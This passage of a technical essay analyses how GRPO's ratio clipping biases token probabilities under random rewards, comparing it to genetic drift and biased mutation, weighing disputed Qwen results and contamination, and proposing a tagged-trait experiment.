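Shao and colleagues put the effect down to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy. It matters when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch, so that the later ones use slightly outdated rollouts. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO then maximises the smaller of

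R × A and clip(R, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

The gradient is zero if the advantage A is positive and R is already above 1.2, or if A is negative and R is already below 0.8. In either case, the token gets no further push in the direction it has already moved. Otherwise the update works as usual.

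If the rewards are random, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so the average push is back toward that range. The expected update is therefore no longer zero, even though the rewards carry no information.

The pull back towards a token's old probability affects common and rare tokens differently, because the limits are proportional to that probability.

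| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Change in log-odds to reach each limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% | −0.23 or +0.19 |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | −0.41 or +0.41 |
| 85% | 68% | none | −0.98 or none |

The upper limit for the token at 85% would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore resist a fall in this token's probability but never a rise. The rare token reaches its upper limit slightly sooner than its lower one, so clipping resists its rises more often than its falls. Small gains by common tokens can accumulate because each batch starts from the probabilities left by the previous one.

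If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, R is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues did this both by using all 1,024 rollouts in one update and by sampling only 128 at a time. They also deleted the clipping from the code while keeping eight updates per batch. Averaged over seeds, none of these versions improved accuracy meaningfully, whereas the runs with clipping improved consistently. Deleting the clipping also made the results vary greatly between runs, a few of which reached high accuracy. Drift would produce this combination of a flat average and wide variation, though Shao and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used.

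Shao and colleagues' two versions with one update per batch can be compared to test the effect of batch size. If the variation comes from drift, runs with batches of 128 rollouts should scatter about 2.8 times as much as runs with batches of 1,024 over the same number of updates. The researchers plot the runs separately but don't report how much the runs vary.

*Rate or Fate?* argues that clipping hardly matters when the learning rate η is small, because it contributes only terms proportional to η². That is reasonable for a trait under selection, whose expected change is proportional to η. But for a neutral trait, the term in η is zero and the variance from drift is also proportional to η², so clipping is negligible only if tokens almost never reach the clipping limits.

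### The comparison with biased mutation

Mutation can also move a neutral gene variant in a consistent direction. If variant a mutates into A at rate u, and A mutates into a at rate v, the expected change in the frequency of A is

u(1−p) − vp

Suppose u is 3 in 10,000 and v is 1 in 10,000. In a large population, the frequency of A then approaches 75% from above or below, although A gives its carriers no advantage. Drift scatters small populations around this path, but their average frequency still moves toward 75%.

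Like biased mutation, clipping can matter even when its effect is much weaker than the noise in a single update. Over many updates, a steady push outgrows the noise, as weak selection outgrows drift. If the push in each update is one twentieth as large as the typical noise, the total push matches the typical total noise after 400 updates.

Unlike mutation, clipping favours whichever variant is already common and makes rare ones rarer. The two mutation rates determine A's eventual frequency, wherever it starts, and mutation keeps bringing back lost variants. The effect of clipping therefore looks more like self-reinforcement, even though no reward is involved.

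### Disputes about the Qwen gains

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Runs with clipping could lose accuracy, while runs without it often improved. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and the researchers calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

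The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because a small correction can add up over many updates. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. If it were 17 times as large as the correction in each update, and all of the correction pushed in the same direction, the correction would overtake the noise after about 290 updates. 300 of Shao's steps contain 2,400 updates.

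The two groups agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, which is what matters most for neutral variants. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The groups disagree about accuracy. Concentrating a model's output on what it already does should raise accuracy only if what it already does is usually right.

Entropy can rise without clipping even if nothing else biases the log-odds. Chen and colleagues prove that for a choice between two options, noise from random rewards lowers expected entropy when the more common option has a probability below about 82%, and raises it above that. The cause is the same bend in the log-odds curve that pulls p slightly towards one half. In a Wright-Fisher population, by contrast, diversity falls on average at every frequency.

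Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation for the gains, based on how much useful credit random rewards take away from correct answers. They show that this loss is smaller and less variable when most answers are already correct, which could explain why stronger models fluctuate less. But by their formula, the average loss equals all the credit that correct answers would have received, so random rewards don't, on average, push the model towards correct answers.

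Contamination is another possible explanation. If the model saw MATH-500 during pretraining, training on random rewards might only make it recall answers more reliably. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but the gains from uninformative rewards largely vanished on the 2025 edition, which is newer than the models. Chen and colleagues reply that a distilled Llama model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its training became unstable. However, they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out contamination.

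The starting accuracy is also doubtful. Shao and colleagues found that putting irrelevant Latin filler text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training. When a trivial change in the prompt can add 19 points, accuracy is a poor measure of drift. How often the model writes Python is a better measure, though the choice to study that habit was far from random.

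### Following a tagged trait through many runs

A cleaner experiment would choose the neutral trait in advance. Researchers could fine-tune a small model to begin half of its solutions with one stock phrase and half with another. The phrases would need to be the same length, because a length limit could otherwise favour the shorter one. Researchers would then train the model on coin-flip rewards and record the log-odds of the first phrase throughout.

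With plain gradient descent, one update per batch, a step size η of 0.2 and 1,000 updates, drift predicts the following scatter between seeds:

| Rollouts per update | Typical scatter in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 0.14 |
| 2,048 | 0.07 |

Five seeds per batch size would be too few, because the researchers could estimate the scatter only to within about 35%. Forty seeds would reduce that error to about 11%, which is small enough to tell whether the scatter halves from one row to the next. Forty would also be enough to detect a bias in the average about a third as large as the scatter. At the largest batch size, the researchers would need around 10,000 responses per measurement to keep sampling error well below the drift.

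Adding two more tags to the model, starting at 20% and 80%, could help identify the kind of bias. Under drift alone, the log-odds of each of the three tags should not change on average. Clipping should raise the tag at 80%, lower the one at 20% and leave the one at 50% unchanged, while a mutation-like bias would pull all three towards the same frequency. Repeating the runs with eight updates per batch, with and without clipping, would show whether clipping is responsible.

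The three batch sizes with one update per batch already require 120 runs. Shao and colleagues needed about 24 hours on eight GPUs for each of their runs, so a model with far fewer than 7 billion weights would be sensible. The same tagged model could then train on correct rewards, with the tags still unrelated to correctness. Any average movement that appears only in those runs would have to come from self-reinforcement or shared weights.
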